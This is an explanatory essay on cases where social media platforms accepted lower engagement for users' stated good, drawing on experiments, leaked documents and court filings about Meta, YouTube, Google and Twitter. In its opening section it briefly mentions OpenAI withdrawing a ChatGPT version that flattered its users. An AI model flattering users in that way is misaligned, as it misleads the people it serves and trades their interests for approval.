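# When platforms accept lower engagement for their users' good: the case evidence, and what it implies for safety at AI labs

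## What counts as giving up engagement, and how the loss is measured

Engagement is whatever users do on an online service that its owner can count, such as clicks, comments, messages and minutes spent. Most large social media companies make their money from advertising, which brings in more when people stay longer, so they design their products to keep people there. In each of these cases, though, a company made a change that could reduce use of its product, and gave the good of its users as a reason: Facebook cut back viral video in its feed, Instagram hid the number of likes under posts, Roblox and Character.AI restricted what children could do on their services, and OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users.

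Restraint here means deliberately accepting lower engagement or revenue for a stated benefit to users. Can a firm that depends on users' attention make that choice and keep to it while its rivals do not? The answer matters to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because a safety measure that makes a chatbot refuse more or flatter less may also send some of its users to a competitor.

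### From minutes to money

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has left the fullest record, mostly because so many people have sued it. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, put the company's 2025 revenue at $201 billion. Nearly all of its income comes from advertising. Advertisements are mixed in with the posts in a feed, so Meta can show more of them during a longer visit, and it can use the data it collects from users to sell advertisers access to particular kinds of people. "More usage correlates with more money," a former Meta advertising executive testified, as quoted in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief from school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google in federal court.

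Meta's daily revenue is roughly the number of people who visit, times the average minutes each person spends, times what Meta earns per minute. Meta calls this last figure "monetizable user value", and an expert witness it has since withdrawn conceded that the company sets goals for it. If earnings per minute held steady, a change that cut time spent by 1% would cost Meta about $2 billion a year, based on its 2025 revenue. The true loss would probably be smaller, since scarcer advertising space can sell for more. Bonuses also went to teams that significantly boosted engagement, according to testimony from Joshua Simons, a former Facebook research scientist who now sits in the British parliament.

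A user's value to a company depends on retention, meaning whether they keep coming back, as well as on how much time they spend today. The longer users stay with a service, the more years the company can show them advertisements. Companies usually measure retention by monthly or daily active users; daily active users (DAU) are the people who use a service on a given day, averaged over a period. Meta's analysts put the lifetime value of someone who joins Facebook at 13 at about $350, more than for those who join later in their teens, because the youngest joiners stay longest. Engagement and retention need not rise together. A feed of shallow, exciting posts, for example, may make each visit longer but lead users to quit the service sooner.

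User welfare is how well off people are by their own considered judgement, or by measures of health and safety. Neither engagement nor retention is a reliable guide to it. *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC* (Rijo, 2026) describes an internal Meta memo, cited by the reporter Jeff Horwitz, according to which users distrusted the company but kept logging in. Meanwhile, Meta's quarterly advertising revenue rose 27% to $59.36 billion. A manager who watched only daily active users and revenue would have missed the users' distrust.

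### Four levels at which a number can be a goal

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, wrote up a day-long workshop at which staff from seven platforms compared notes with academics. They point out that when people say a platform "maximises" something, they can mean four different things, depending on where in the company the number serves as an objective. Suppose a team wants to push down posts with misleading headlines. (The figures for this example are invented.)

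The team works by adjusting the ranking formula. For every post a user might see, software estimates the probability of a click, a comment and so on, multiplies each estimate by a weight, and adds up the results. Suppose post A has a misleading headline, a 10% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.2, while post B is honest but duller, with a 7% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.8. If clicks have a weight of 1 and quality has no weight, A ranks first. If the team gives quality a weight of 0.1, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.15, so B ranks first and the feed loses about three clicks for every hundred times it fills the top place.

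Next, the company runs a launch test, a randomised experiment usually lasting one or two weeks, to decide whether to release the change. Some users get the new formula and the rest keep the old one. The test might show that clicks are down 1% and quality is up. If the company's rule is to release nothing that lowers clicks, it will reject the change, even if the team had good intentions when it set the weight.

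If the company releases the new formula, it can keep a random group of users, called a holdout, on the old one for months or years and then compare the two groups. Teams often have goals measured against a holdout over six to twelve months. A team responsible for daily active users (DAU) relative to the holdout wants to know whether people who see fewer misleading headlines come back more or less often, and has little reason to care about clicks in week two.

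The top level consists of goals for the whole company or a large team, such as total daily active users, revenue, and perhaps the share of views that go to posts which break the rules. Nobody can see the effect of the headline change at this level, because hundreds of other changes, the seasons, and competitors' actions that year obscure it.

A company can give up clicks in its ranking formula, lose 1% of engagement in the launch test, and still have more daily users a year later than it would have had otherwise. In that case the change was a good investment and hardly a sacrifice. A loss that persists in comparison with a holdout group is much better evidence of a sacrifice.

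Short tests can understate a loss as well as overstate it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook gave some users a feed ordered mostly from newest to oldest. Time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended. In another experiment, in 2020, similar feeds cut average time spent over three months by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. These figures give a rough benchmark for how much time spent a platform loses when it almost entirely stops ranking by predicted engagement.

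The tests have two further gaps. The ranking experiments discussed at the workshop covered only the people reading the feed, so they don't measure whether writers stop using misleading headlines when those headlines no longer attract as many readers. The second gap matters more for restraint. Changes to ranking can alter how often people report particular bad experiences, such as harassment, but Cunningham and colleagues found that they seldom shift satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. The person deciding on a launch therefore has a figure for the lost engagement, to one decimal place, but very often has none for the benefit to users.

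### Four questions for each case

Plenty of changes that lower use are not restraint, or stop being restraint after a few months. Four questions help to sort them:

- Did the company foresee the loss, and did it measure it?
- What drove the decision?
- Did the change survive?
- What did rivals do?

A platform has given up engagement only if it expected the loss when it released the change, and unless someone measured the loss, it may not be real. The best evidence would be a forecast or launch test from before the release and a holdout result from well after it, but few public cases have both.

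Motive is harder to establish. Most platforms already give quality substantial weight in ranking, and so give up some engagement, at least in the short run. Cunningham and colleagues list their possible reasons: keeping users for longer, satisfying advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press, and ethics. Nearly all of these are self-interested. Compulsion has to be distinguished from both self-interest and ethics. In August 2026 Meta accepted a hard daily time limit for minors as part of its $17 billion settlement with 47 states. The limit should reduce use, but it is poor evidence of what Meta would do voluntarily.

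Survival matters because a company can publicly remove a feature and later bring it back, or turn a protection from a default (the setting users have unless they change it) into an option that few people will ever find. The press tends to cover the removal more than what happens later.

The best evidence that rivals matter comes from the US Federal Trade Commission's failed attempt to prove in court that Meta was a monopolist. According to ProMarket, one experiment in the case paid people $4 an hour to use Facebook and Instagram less. They moved more of that time to TikTok, YouTube and the Chrome browser than to Snapchat, and the judge concluded that people who cannot use Meta's apps "turn first to TikTok and YouTube". A company that gives up engagement may therefore do its users no good if they spend the time on a rival's product that is run the same way.

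### What the evidence can bear

The best evidence for the size of a loss is a published experiment, followed by a leaked internal document, a court filing, and an executive's statement, in that order. Internal documents are the best evidence for motive, because an experiment doesn't show why a company acted.

Outsiders can check the design and arithmetic of a published experiment, but not the company's choice of what to publish, and the same is true of other company research. In 2018 Meta's researchers surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users about "problematic use", roughly use that people feel guilty about or unable to control and that harms their sleep, relationships or work. According to the plaintiffs' *Omnibus Opposition*, the internal result was that 3.1% had severe problematic use and 55% had mild problematic use. Meta's published research gave 3.1% as an upper bound. If the plaintiffs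 are right, readers of the published research would not have learned about the 55%.

Employees are usually franker about losses in leaked documents, since they wrote them for one another. But a slide deck records only one stage of a debate, and the people who made the decision may never have seen it. MLex (2026) reports that lawyers for the states suing Meta showed jurors a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were redacting teen safety information meant for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. Employees also write with leaks in mind. One person at Meta objected to a catchy acronym for a study of teenagers because it would sound more interesting if it leaked.

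A court filing is valuable evidence because it contains sworn testimony and real documents, but an adversary picked the quotations, sometimes only a few words from a long exhibit. In their brief, the school districts also had to persuade a judge only that enough facts were in dispute for a trial, which is a lower standard than proving their case.

Executives' statements can mislead even when every word is defensible. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told Congress that he did not give the Instagram team goals for increasing time spent. In 2026, a Los Angeles trial ended with Meta and Google liable for $6 million (Fortune, 2026). During the trial, the plaintiff's lawyer confronted Zuckerberg with a 2022 document of "milestones", which projected that average daily use of Instagram would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg denied that milestones were goals. KQ2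 reported that he described the figures as what Meta would "expect to see" if it did its work well, and the Daily Journal reported that he called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the product valuable. His statements to Congress and at trial could both be true if the 46 minutes was a forecast for the company and no team was held responsible for reaching it. Still, an employee who read the document would have had little doubt that Meta wanted time spent to rise. Such statements are useful for establishing what a company promised and when.

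The record is also skewed, because firms announce their sacrifices but not their refusals, and plaintiffs have no reason to show a jury a defendant's good deeds. Simons, for example, recalled that Meta's advertising system was showing new mothers ads liable to make them feel bad about their bodies. A colleague worked on a fix but could not get it released, because fewer people would have clicked. Without the litigation, hardly anyone outside Meta would know of this. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that, according to newly unredacted documents, Meta also rebuffed internal efforts to study its effect on teenagers' health. Neither firms nor plaintiffs have much reason to publicize a routine adjustment to the weight on quality in a ranking formula. The known cases can therefore show that firms sometimes give up engagement, what they lost and how it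 ended, but not how often this happens.

### Whether less use helps users

Accepting lower engagement is only worthwhile if users are better off for it, and that is less obvious than much of the public debate assumes. Nowak (2026), in *What can we learn from Australia’s social media ban for teens?*, notes a lack of clear evidence that the apps harm the majority of adolescents. Many studies find that heavy users are unhappier, but unhappy people may use the apps more. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning some people to stop using the apps.

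Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They recruited 2,844 people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day, through Facebook advertisements that did not mention the subject of the study. Each participant named the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate their account, under rules that made it in their interest to answer honestly. The researchers randomly split the 58% who had asked for less than $102 into two groups, paying each person in one group $102 to deactivate and leaving the control group as it was. They checked public profile pages and found that more than 90% kept to the agreement. Fewer than 2% of the sample failed to finish the final survey.

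Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and less time on other social media. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations on an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Allcott and colleagues put this at 25–40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help therapy, and they note that correlational methods would have produced a far larger figure. The group that deactivated knew less about the news (down 0.19 standard deviations), but its political views were also less polarised (down 0.16). Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using the Facebook app about 12 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 23%.

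The median user wanted $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks and the mean was $180, which comes to several hundred billion dollars of value a year across all American users. After a month away, people wanted less money to give up a further month, but at most 13% less. Users therefore value Facebook highly, even though they report feeling slightly better without it. Valuations and reported feelings are both measures of user welfare, and the experiment doesn't establish which should take priority.

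Allcott and colleagues warn that their participants were younger, better educated and more left-wing than the average user, that most of the outcomes were self-reported, and that the effects might differ if a whole society left Facebook rather than a few individuals. Deactivation also takes away a full hour, while a platform that changes its ranking or a button may take away only a minute or two, and the effect may not shrink in proportion. The drop in other social media use is also hard to reconcile with the evidence in the monopoly case. TikTok had only just launched in the United States in 2018, which may explain the difference. If so, a company that gave up minutes today would lose more of them to rivals.

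Meta began its own experiment, Project Mercury, in late 2019. It planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who kept using them. The data would come from surveys by the research firm Nielsen, smartphone data and Meta's own logs. The researchers thought their design was much better than those of outside studies. In a pilot, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then halted the project, saying that the "existing media narrative" about the company had biased the participants' answers.

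The school districts argue that Meta found causal evidence of harm and hid it. Their brief quotes an employee who insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another who worried about Meta's resemblance to tobacco companies that had kept quiet about cigarettes. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, asked whether it was "really possible" to attribute the whole effect to the media. The districts say Meta lied in December 2020 when it answered "No" to senators who asked whether it could determine if increased use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression.

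Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). In posts that Newsio reproduces, he said the pilot had found only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. He said this matched other public deactivation studies and showed nothing about the product's actual effect. In another post, quoted by Legal Reader, he said the pilot was meant to test whether the design could overcome such expectation effects, and that the study ended because the design could not.

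Stone's objection has some force. Nobody can leave Facebook without knowing it, so there is no placebo, and the same doubt applies to the result of Allcott and colleagues. The districts also overstate the pilot when they contrast it with the answer to the Senate, because the senators asked about teenage girls and the brief's account of the pilot gives no ages, sample size or effect size. But a flawed pilot is normally a reason to improve the design. Researchers can ask people beforehand how they think Facebook affects them, then check whether only those who think it harms them improve. And if the finding merely repeated what public studies had shown, Meta would have had little to lose by publishing it.

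## When a short-term loss becomes a long-term gain

People who get too many notifications usually grow irritated, start swiping them away unread and switch them off some months later, rather than deleting the app right away. If the company then sends fewer, it immediately loses the visits that the extra alerts had prompted, but the irritation takes far longer to fade. Distrust of misleading headlines and the habit of checking an app also change slowly. A two-week launch test therefore captures nearly all of the loss from such a change and very little of the benefit, so it can't show whether the loss will last or lead to a long-term gain.

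### Fewer notifications and fewer ads

In one experiment, Facebook's analysts sent a group of users only a few notifications, choosing those that each person seemed most likely to rate five out of five in a survey. At first these users visited less. According to *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a post by five members of the team, the analysts suspected that more satisfied users would eventually visit more often, so they left the experiment running. The group's use gradually rose again, and after a year they were using Facebook more than they would have with the usual number of notifications.

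The analysts described the shape of the recovery but gave no percentages, so outsiders can't judge how deep the dip was. Their explanation, that people who are disturbed less visit more often on their own, is plausible. *Push Notifications*, a guide for engineers, adds that users who get unwelcome alerts may turn them off or uninstall the app, and the company then permanently loses a way to reach them. But Meta risked a year of lower use only among the people in an experiment, a much smaller risk than changing the product for everyone.

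Some cuts in notifications don't lower engagement even at first. In 2022 Meta described how Instagram's engineers had randomly dropped half of the notifications containing a daily digest of friends' stories, and used the results to predict which users would open the app because of the digest. Many heavy users would have opened it anyway. Instagram stopped sending them the digest, which substantially reduced the number of digests it sent without lowering engagement.

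A later Instagram system penalises repetitive notifications. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that the system significantly cut the daily number of notifications while raising the click-through rate. This is weaker evidence because the click-through rate is clicks divided by notifications sent, so it rises whenever a company drops the notifications people ignore most, even if total clicks fall.

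Google has published the most careful work on separating slow effects from fast ones. It studied ads on the search page, where users who keep seeing poor ads gradually learn to ignore all ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why the effects are hard to separate. If one group sees fewer ads for three months while another sees the usual number, comparing their clicks mixes two effects. The first group has fewer ads to click on, but it may also have come to trust ads more.

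Google solved this by showing both groups the same pages again after the three months. Any remaining difference had to come from what users had learned. This method produces no result until the experiment ends, so the team also drew a fresh group of users each day and showed them the reduced ads for that day only. Each day, the fresh group and the long-exposed group saw the same version of the page and differed only in what they had seen before. In all ten changes to the number and ranking of ads that the team plotted, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, quickly at first and then more slowly.

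*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on drove this learning. Google acted on the finding and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. A conventional short test would have counted the cut as lost revenue, but Google's team estimated that long-term revenue would rise on balance.

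That estimate combines several effects. *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* (Gwern, 2017) notes that the Google paper doesn't report how much of the benefit came from people staying or searching more, and how much from their clicking on more of the ads they saw. Gwern also ran a test on a personal website, switching banner ads on and off in two-day blocks for more than nine months. The results implied that showing ads to every visitor would reduce total traffic by about 14%. Gwern's review of similar work includes much larger services. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that varied the density of ads, and Gwern's review puts the loss of feed activity from ads there at 12%. For the music service Pandora, the review gives a loss of 7.5% of listening hours, based on a trial of nearly two years.

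In an experiment, Facebook showed no ads to a holdout group of users for nine years. Collis reports in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that there was no significant difference between how much these users and others valued Facebook. If annoyance with ads steadily made people value a service less, nine years should have been long enough to see the effect. Perhaps people mind ads in a feed less than ads that get in the way of a search. Ads may also reduce how much people use a service without changing what they would pay to keep it.

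### Demoting what people click on and regret

In 2015, YouTube noticed that sensational, tabloid-style videos were appearing on users' homepages and began to rank them lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. A team deciding at three weeks, already longer than most launch tests, would have seen only the loss. Cunningham and colleagues take these figures from Cristos Goodrow, who ran YouTube's recommendation system, by way of a book by the investor John Doerr.

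Goodrow later gave a slightly different account in a 2021 post for YouTube. He wrote that demoting such videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, and he did not mention a dip. Both accounts can be true, in which case watch time swung by about a percentage point in roughly two months. That would be a quick recovery compared with the one in Facebook's notifications case. But 0.5% is a small effect, so a margin of error would be useful.

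Facebook ran the opposite experiment, giving a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking rules that push down poor material. The rules that mattered most were those against misleading headlines and against "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw around 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues take the first result from a leaked internal document and the second from a book by Jeff Horwitz, and they don't say how large the eventual loss was. Still, this is probably the best evidence that low-quality content drives people away, because the experiment lasted eight times as long as YouTube's three months. It also shows how a company could damage its product by relying on short tests, since removing each rule against clickbait would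 look like an improvement.

YouTube's best-known change is a weaker example than it seems. Until 2012 its system recommended the videos people were most likely to click, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. On 15 March 2012 it began favouring videos that kept people watching. Views fell by about 20% in one day, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Goodrow recalled that "everybody was going to have a heart attack". Some people who made misleading videos lost much of their income, and one told Goodrow he would be unable to pay his mortgage.

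Yet just as many people kept visiting the site. In its own announcement that year, YouTube wrote that time spent watching had increased immediately. The 20% drop was only in the measure YouTube was abandoning. Its income depended more on the new one, since people who watch for longer see more ads. Managers needed some courage to let their main metric fall by a fifth, but they were not giving up engagement overall.

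The new measure had the same kind of fault as the old one. Goodrow said in AI Podcast Clips' *YouTube Algorithm Basics* that he once ended up watching *Under Siege 2* late at night and would have said the next day that he wished he had gone to bed. YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos, and it counts only time spent on those rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was working on a measure of "quality watch time", partly to answer criticism that its service was addictive and socially corrosive. So users aren't necessarily better off when use recovers after a change.

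### The arithmetic of waiting

A made-up example shows how long a company might have to wait. Suppose it halves its notifications, and that after t months the change in use, in per cent, is

1 − 4e^(−0.25t).

The same formula can be written as −3 + 4(1 − e^(−0.25t)). The −3 is the visits that the missing alerts would have prompted, which the company loses permanently from the first day. The second term is goodwill, which grows along the kind of curve Google found and eventually adds 4%. In the long run, use is 1% higher than it would have been.

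Use is down 3% on the first day and still down about 2.5% after two weeks, when the launch test ends. It returns to its old level after about 5.5 months. By then the company has lost use equal to 6.5% of a normal month, or about two days' worth. It makes up that loss about 15.7 months after the first day.

| Quarter after the change | Average change in use | Accumulated gain or loss, as a share of one month's use |
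|---|---|---|
| 1st | −1.8% | −5.4% |
| 2nd | −0.3% | −6.4% |
| 3rd | +0.4% | −5.3% |
| 4th | +0.7% | −3.2% |
| 5th | +0.9% | −0.6% |
| 6th | +0.9% | +2.2% |

A manager whose bonus depends on quarterly use would report two bad quarters in a row, the first very bad. The manager would do better to reject the change after the launch test, or undo it at the first quarterly review, before any of the benefit appeared in the results. A yearly bonus would help less than one might expect, because how the target measures use matters as much as the period it covers. Average use over the whole year would still be down about 0.3%, while a comparison with a holdout group in month twelve would show a gain of 0.8%.

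The company as a whole has little reason to be so impatient. Suppose it discounts future use at a constant rate. The change is worth making as long as the company values use a year from now at more than about 37% of use today, and few established businesses discount the future that steeply. If such a company rejects the change, the most likely reasons are that its managers face shorter deadlines than its owners do, or that nobody knew use would later start to rise.

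A protective change that has succeeded is still at risk of being reversed, because the same short test that would have shown a loss from introducing it would show a gain from undoing it. Suppose that after a year a new manager brings the old notifications back. The lost visits return at once, while the goodwill fades gradually. If it fades at the rate it grew, a two-week test would show use up by about 2.5%, and the manager's decision would look very good for a few months.

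*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) analyses a more general version of the problem. In its model, each item an app shows brings in some revenue and raises or lowers the user's satisfaction, which determines how likely the user is to come back. Winning back users who have left is harder than keeping current ones. The app's owner wants to maximise total revenue over time, counting later revenue for less.

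The owner should give up revenue now when a small rise in satisfaction makes people much more likely to return. Calvano and colleagues also find that if lapsed users become harder to win back, the owner's revenue normally falls, but users may use the app more because the owner has more reason to avoid losing them. Both results assume that the owner knows how users respond to satisfaction, which a manager doesn't know two weeks after a launch. Calvano and colleagues also give methods for an owner who starts without that knowledge and learns from one user after another. But these methods rely on the total revenue each user brings in over time, so the owner would still have to wait.

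A change that permanently lowers use by 2.5% would look the same in a launch test as the one in the example. Longer tests help, and Goodrow said that YouTube's run from a week to several months. But in the example, use would still be down by 0.9% after three months, the usual length of Google's studies. Google therefore built statistical models that predict the long-run effect from early measures of ad quality. Because it had so few completed long studies to base them on, its team warned that models could fit past results well but predict new ones badly. The models worked for changes to which ads people saw, but the team found the effects of page design changes much harder to predict.

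### Losses that stay

In 2016, Twitter began ranking its main feed by predicted relevance but left a random 1% of its users worldwide on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) describes this holdout group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts. Years later, its members were still seeing about 38% fewer posts a day than other users, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who take the figure from *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023). Several other companies told the same workshop that they had kept users on chronological feeds for months or years, and that the losses in time spent and retention had lasted. The 2020 trials of such feeds on Facebook and Instagram fit this pattern.

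Huszár and colleagues expect comparisons between the groups, such as the 38% gap, to understate the effect of ranking, because people in the holdout still saw posts that users with ranked feeds had chosen to share. But Twitter also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the gap could have stayed wide because the ranked feed kept getting better at holding attention, even if the chronological users had partly recovered. Neither point makes it likely that a loss of this size would have disappeared with more time.

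It also isn't obvious that the chronological feed was better for people. About 8% more of the posts its users saw were "marginally abusive", meaning roughly that they came close to breaking the rules. But users saw far fewer posts overall, so they would have seen about a third fewer marginally abusive ones. Whether this protected them depends on whether harm comes from the share of bad posts in a feed or from the number.

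A more direct test of protecting users also found a loss. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads. This may well be a lasting loss, because people who dislike harassment can still find an argument hard to leave. But six weeks is too short to be sure. In the example above, use would still be down by about 1.7% after six weeks and would not recover for another four months.

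The changes that produced long-term gains mostly removed things that users disliked soon after encountering them, such as an irrelevant alert or a video that didn't match its title. A chronological feed also removes a useful service, because someone who follows hundreds of accounts may miss the few posts they most wanted to see. A company should probably expect lost engagement to return if it came from annoying people, and to stay lost if the change took away something people wanted, whether or not it was good for them. Many protective measures take away things people want, and these won't become profitable however long the company waits.

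### Which results become public

The published recoveries are probably a favourable sample. Facebook, Google and YouTube each chose to describe a case in which treating users better was good for business. The team behind the notification trial would have had much less reason to write about it if use had still been down after a year, and their employer would have had less reason to let them. If twenty teams tried protective changes and three saw use recover, outsiders would mostly hear about the three. Gwern makes the same point about advertising, where the large firms presumably know a lot about how much ads reduce traffic but have no incentive to publicise it.

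Companies also choose which tests to continue. They normally end a test that looks bad after two weeks, unless somebody has a specific reason to expect a recovery, as Facebook's analysts did. This makes recoveries look more common than they are among protective changes in general. It also means that companies must have dropped some changes that would have produced long-term gains, without finding out. We can't tell from the published cases which of these errors is larger.

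There is less reason to suspect that Twitter's result was selected for being favourable. Bandy and Lazovich were studying how much abusive material people see, and they found the difference in total use incidentally. The workshop participants were also comparing notes with other specialists and had no good news to advertise. The losses lasted in this evidence, which companies had the least reason to select.

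## Facebook's cut in viral video and the ranking that followed, from 2017

In the last three months of 2017 Facebook, as Meta was then called, began showing people fewer viral videos. On 31 January 2018 it announced at the top of its quarterly results that this had reduced the time people spent on the service by roughly 50 million hours a day. Facebook (2018) explained that it wanted people's time to be "well spent". This is probably the best-known case of a company announcing that it had accepted lower engagement.

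On a call with analysts that evening, Zuckerberg put the loss at about 5% of all time spent. He said Facebook didn't normally share such figures, but that this one showed how committed the company was (*META Q4 2017 Earnings Call* transcript). Spread across 1.4 billion daily users, the loss was just over two minutes per person a day, out of about 43. BuzzFeed reported 1.4 minutes, apparently because it divided the lost hours among monthly users instead of daily ones.

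The number of daily users in the United States and Canada also fell for the first time, by 700,000 to 184 million. David Wehner, the chief financial officer, said the changes had contributed to this fall but he didn't expect it to continue. Facebook's shares dropped more than 4% in after-hours trading. Later that evening they were up 1.4%, as Reuters reported in *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*. Investors had some reason to be reassured, since quarterly revenue was 47% higher than a year earlier and the average ad price had risen 43%.

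The changes may not have caused the whole loss. One investor asked how Facebook could distinguish their effect from factors outside its control, and Zuckerberg mostly avoided the question, according to AdExchanger's *Facebook Time Spent Falls, Daily Users Decline In North America* (2018). Nieman Lab's *Is Facebook celebrating time better spent, or time spent elsewhere?* (2018) noted that the audience-measurement firms Nielsen and Comscore had both found Americans spending fewer minutes on the site. Brian Wieser, a financial analyst, suggested that Facebook might have been responding to a decline it had already seen. A test comparing users with and without the changes would separate their effect from such a decline. Facebook's 5% figure may well come from a test like this, but the company described it only as an estimate.

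### Points for comments

On 11 January 2018, Facebook announced a larger change, which it was only starting to introduce and whose effect isn't included in the 50 million hours. Until then, Zuckerberg had told the teams building Facebook to show each user the most relevant posts. Now he wanted them to get friends and relatives talking to one another more. The company called the new goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Zuckerberg warned publicly that he expected time spent and some measures of engagement to fall.

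Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used leaked documents to describe how the company scored these interactions:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry", reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare with text, RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. It ranked posts by their predicted interactions, and its software could use more than 10,000 signals to make the predictions, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*.

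A made-up example shows the effect. Post A is a holiday photo, and a user has a 10% chance of liking it, a 2% chance of giving it an emoji reaction and a 0.5% chance of writing a substantial comment. Its score is 0.10 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 + 0.005 × 30 = 0.35. Post B is an article that insults half its readers, and those chances are 3%, 3% and 2%. It scores 0.78 and ranks first, although it would get about a third fewer responses. Even if Facebook doubled Post A's score to 0.70 for coming from a friend, Post B would still rank first.

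Facebook's ranking gave an angry comment as many points as a kind one. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all of these counted as significant, they scored as much as 480,000 likes. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content, while news videos and articles on self-care and animals did poorly.

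Peretti had an interest in complaining, because BuzzFeed had lost traffic to Facebook's changes, but Facebook's data scientists took his complaint seriously and identified a further cause. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rise in someone's feed because of how strangers were likely to react to it. The researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. Nieman Lab (2021) recalled an outside report from 2019, which found that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages, Fox News's most of all.

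People who wrote posts for a living adapted quickly. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team had moved from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team attributed the change to the new ranking. Spanish parties told Facebook that they tried to avoid harsh attacks, but "you use what works". These are the parties' own accounts, and politicians may prefer to blame an algorithm for their negative campaigning. Still, Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and the points system gave all of them the same incentive.

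### Why Facebook did it

Zuckerberg's main public reason was research on well-being. He told analysts that connecting with people on social media correlates with long-term happiness and health, and that passively watching videos or reading articles may not. A correlation is weak support for such a large change, but Facebook's researchers had already examined the argument and acknowledged the previous month that too much passive scrolling could be harmful.

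Facebook was also in political trouble. In 2017 it disclosed that Russian agents had used it to try to influence American voters, and that 126 million Americans might have seen their posts and ads. Reuters attributed the overhaul of the feed partly to this. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's 2016 digital campaign, said Facebook executives told Republicans in June 2018 that the changes were meant to counter misinformation. He thought the real target was conservative video, so he is not a neutral witness. He may also have been recalling a separate change, made in early 2018, to favour widely trusted news sources.

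Internal memos also described a fear that people would eventually stop using Facebook altogether, which the company publicised much less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Original posts, such as a photo and a few words about a dog that had died, had been declining for years despite the company's attempts to stop it. According to Hagey and Horwitz, one data scientist later wrote that teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they concluded that video and other professional content was probably part of the cause. In a training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

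Zuckerberg was open about the commercial case. In a post quoted in WBGO's *We're Spending Less Time On Facebook, And Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great*, he wrote that time people spend interacting in the feed is "more profitable" than time they spend passively consuming video or news. He argued that people will look at ads to get to something they care about, but will skip a viral video if an ad gets in the way. Wehner explained that Facebook's ad sales depend more on how many posts people view than on how many minutes they stay, and someone who watches one long video sees few ads.

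Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, told the same analysts that Facebook was making the changes because they were right for its community, not to raise or lower revenue. She may have been sincere. But Facebook had both ethical and commercial reasons to adopt MSI, so the decision can't show which it would have followed if they had conflicted.

### Better for retention than for users

In tests in August 2018, time spent fell, as Facebook had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. These were largely the results the company had hoped for, and because it feared losing users, it had reason to accept the drop in time spent.

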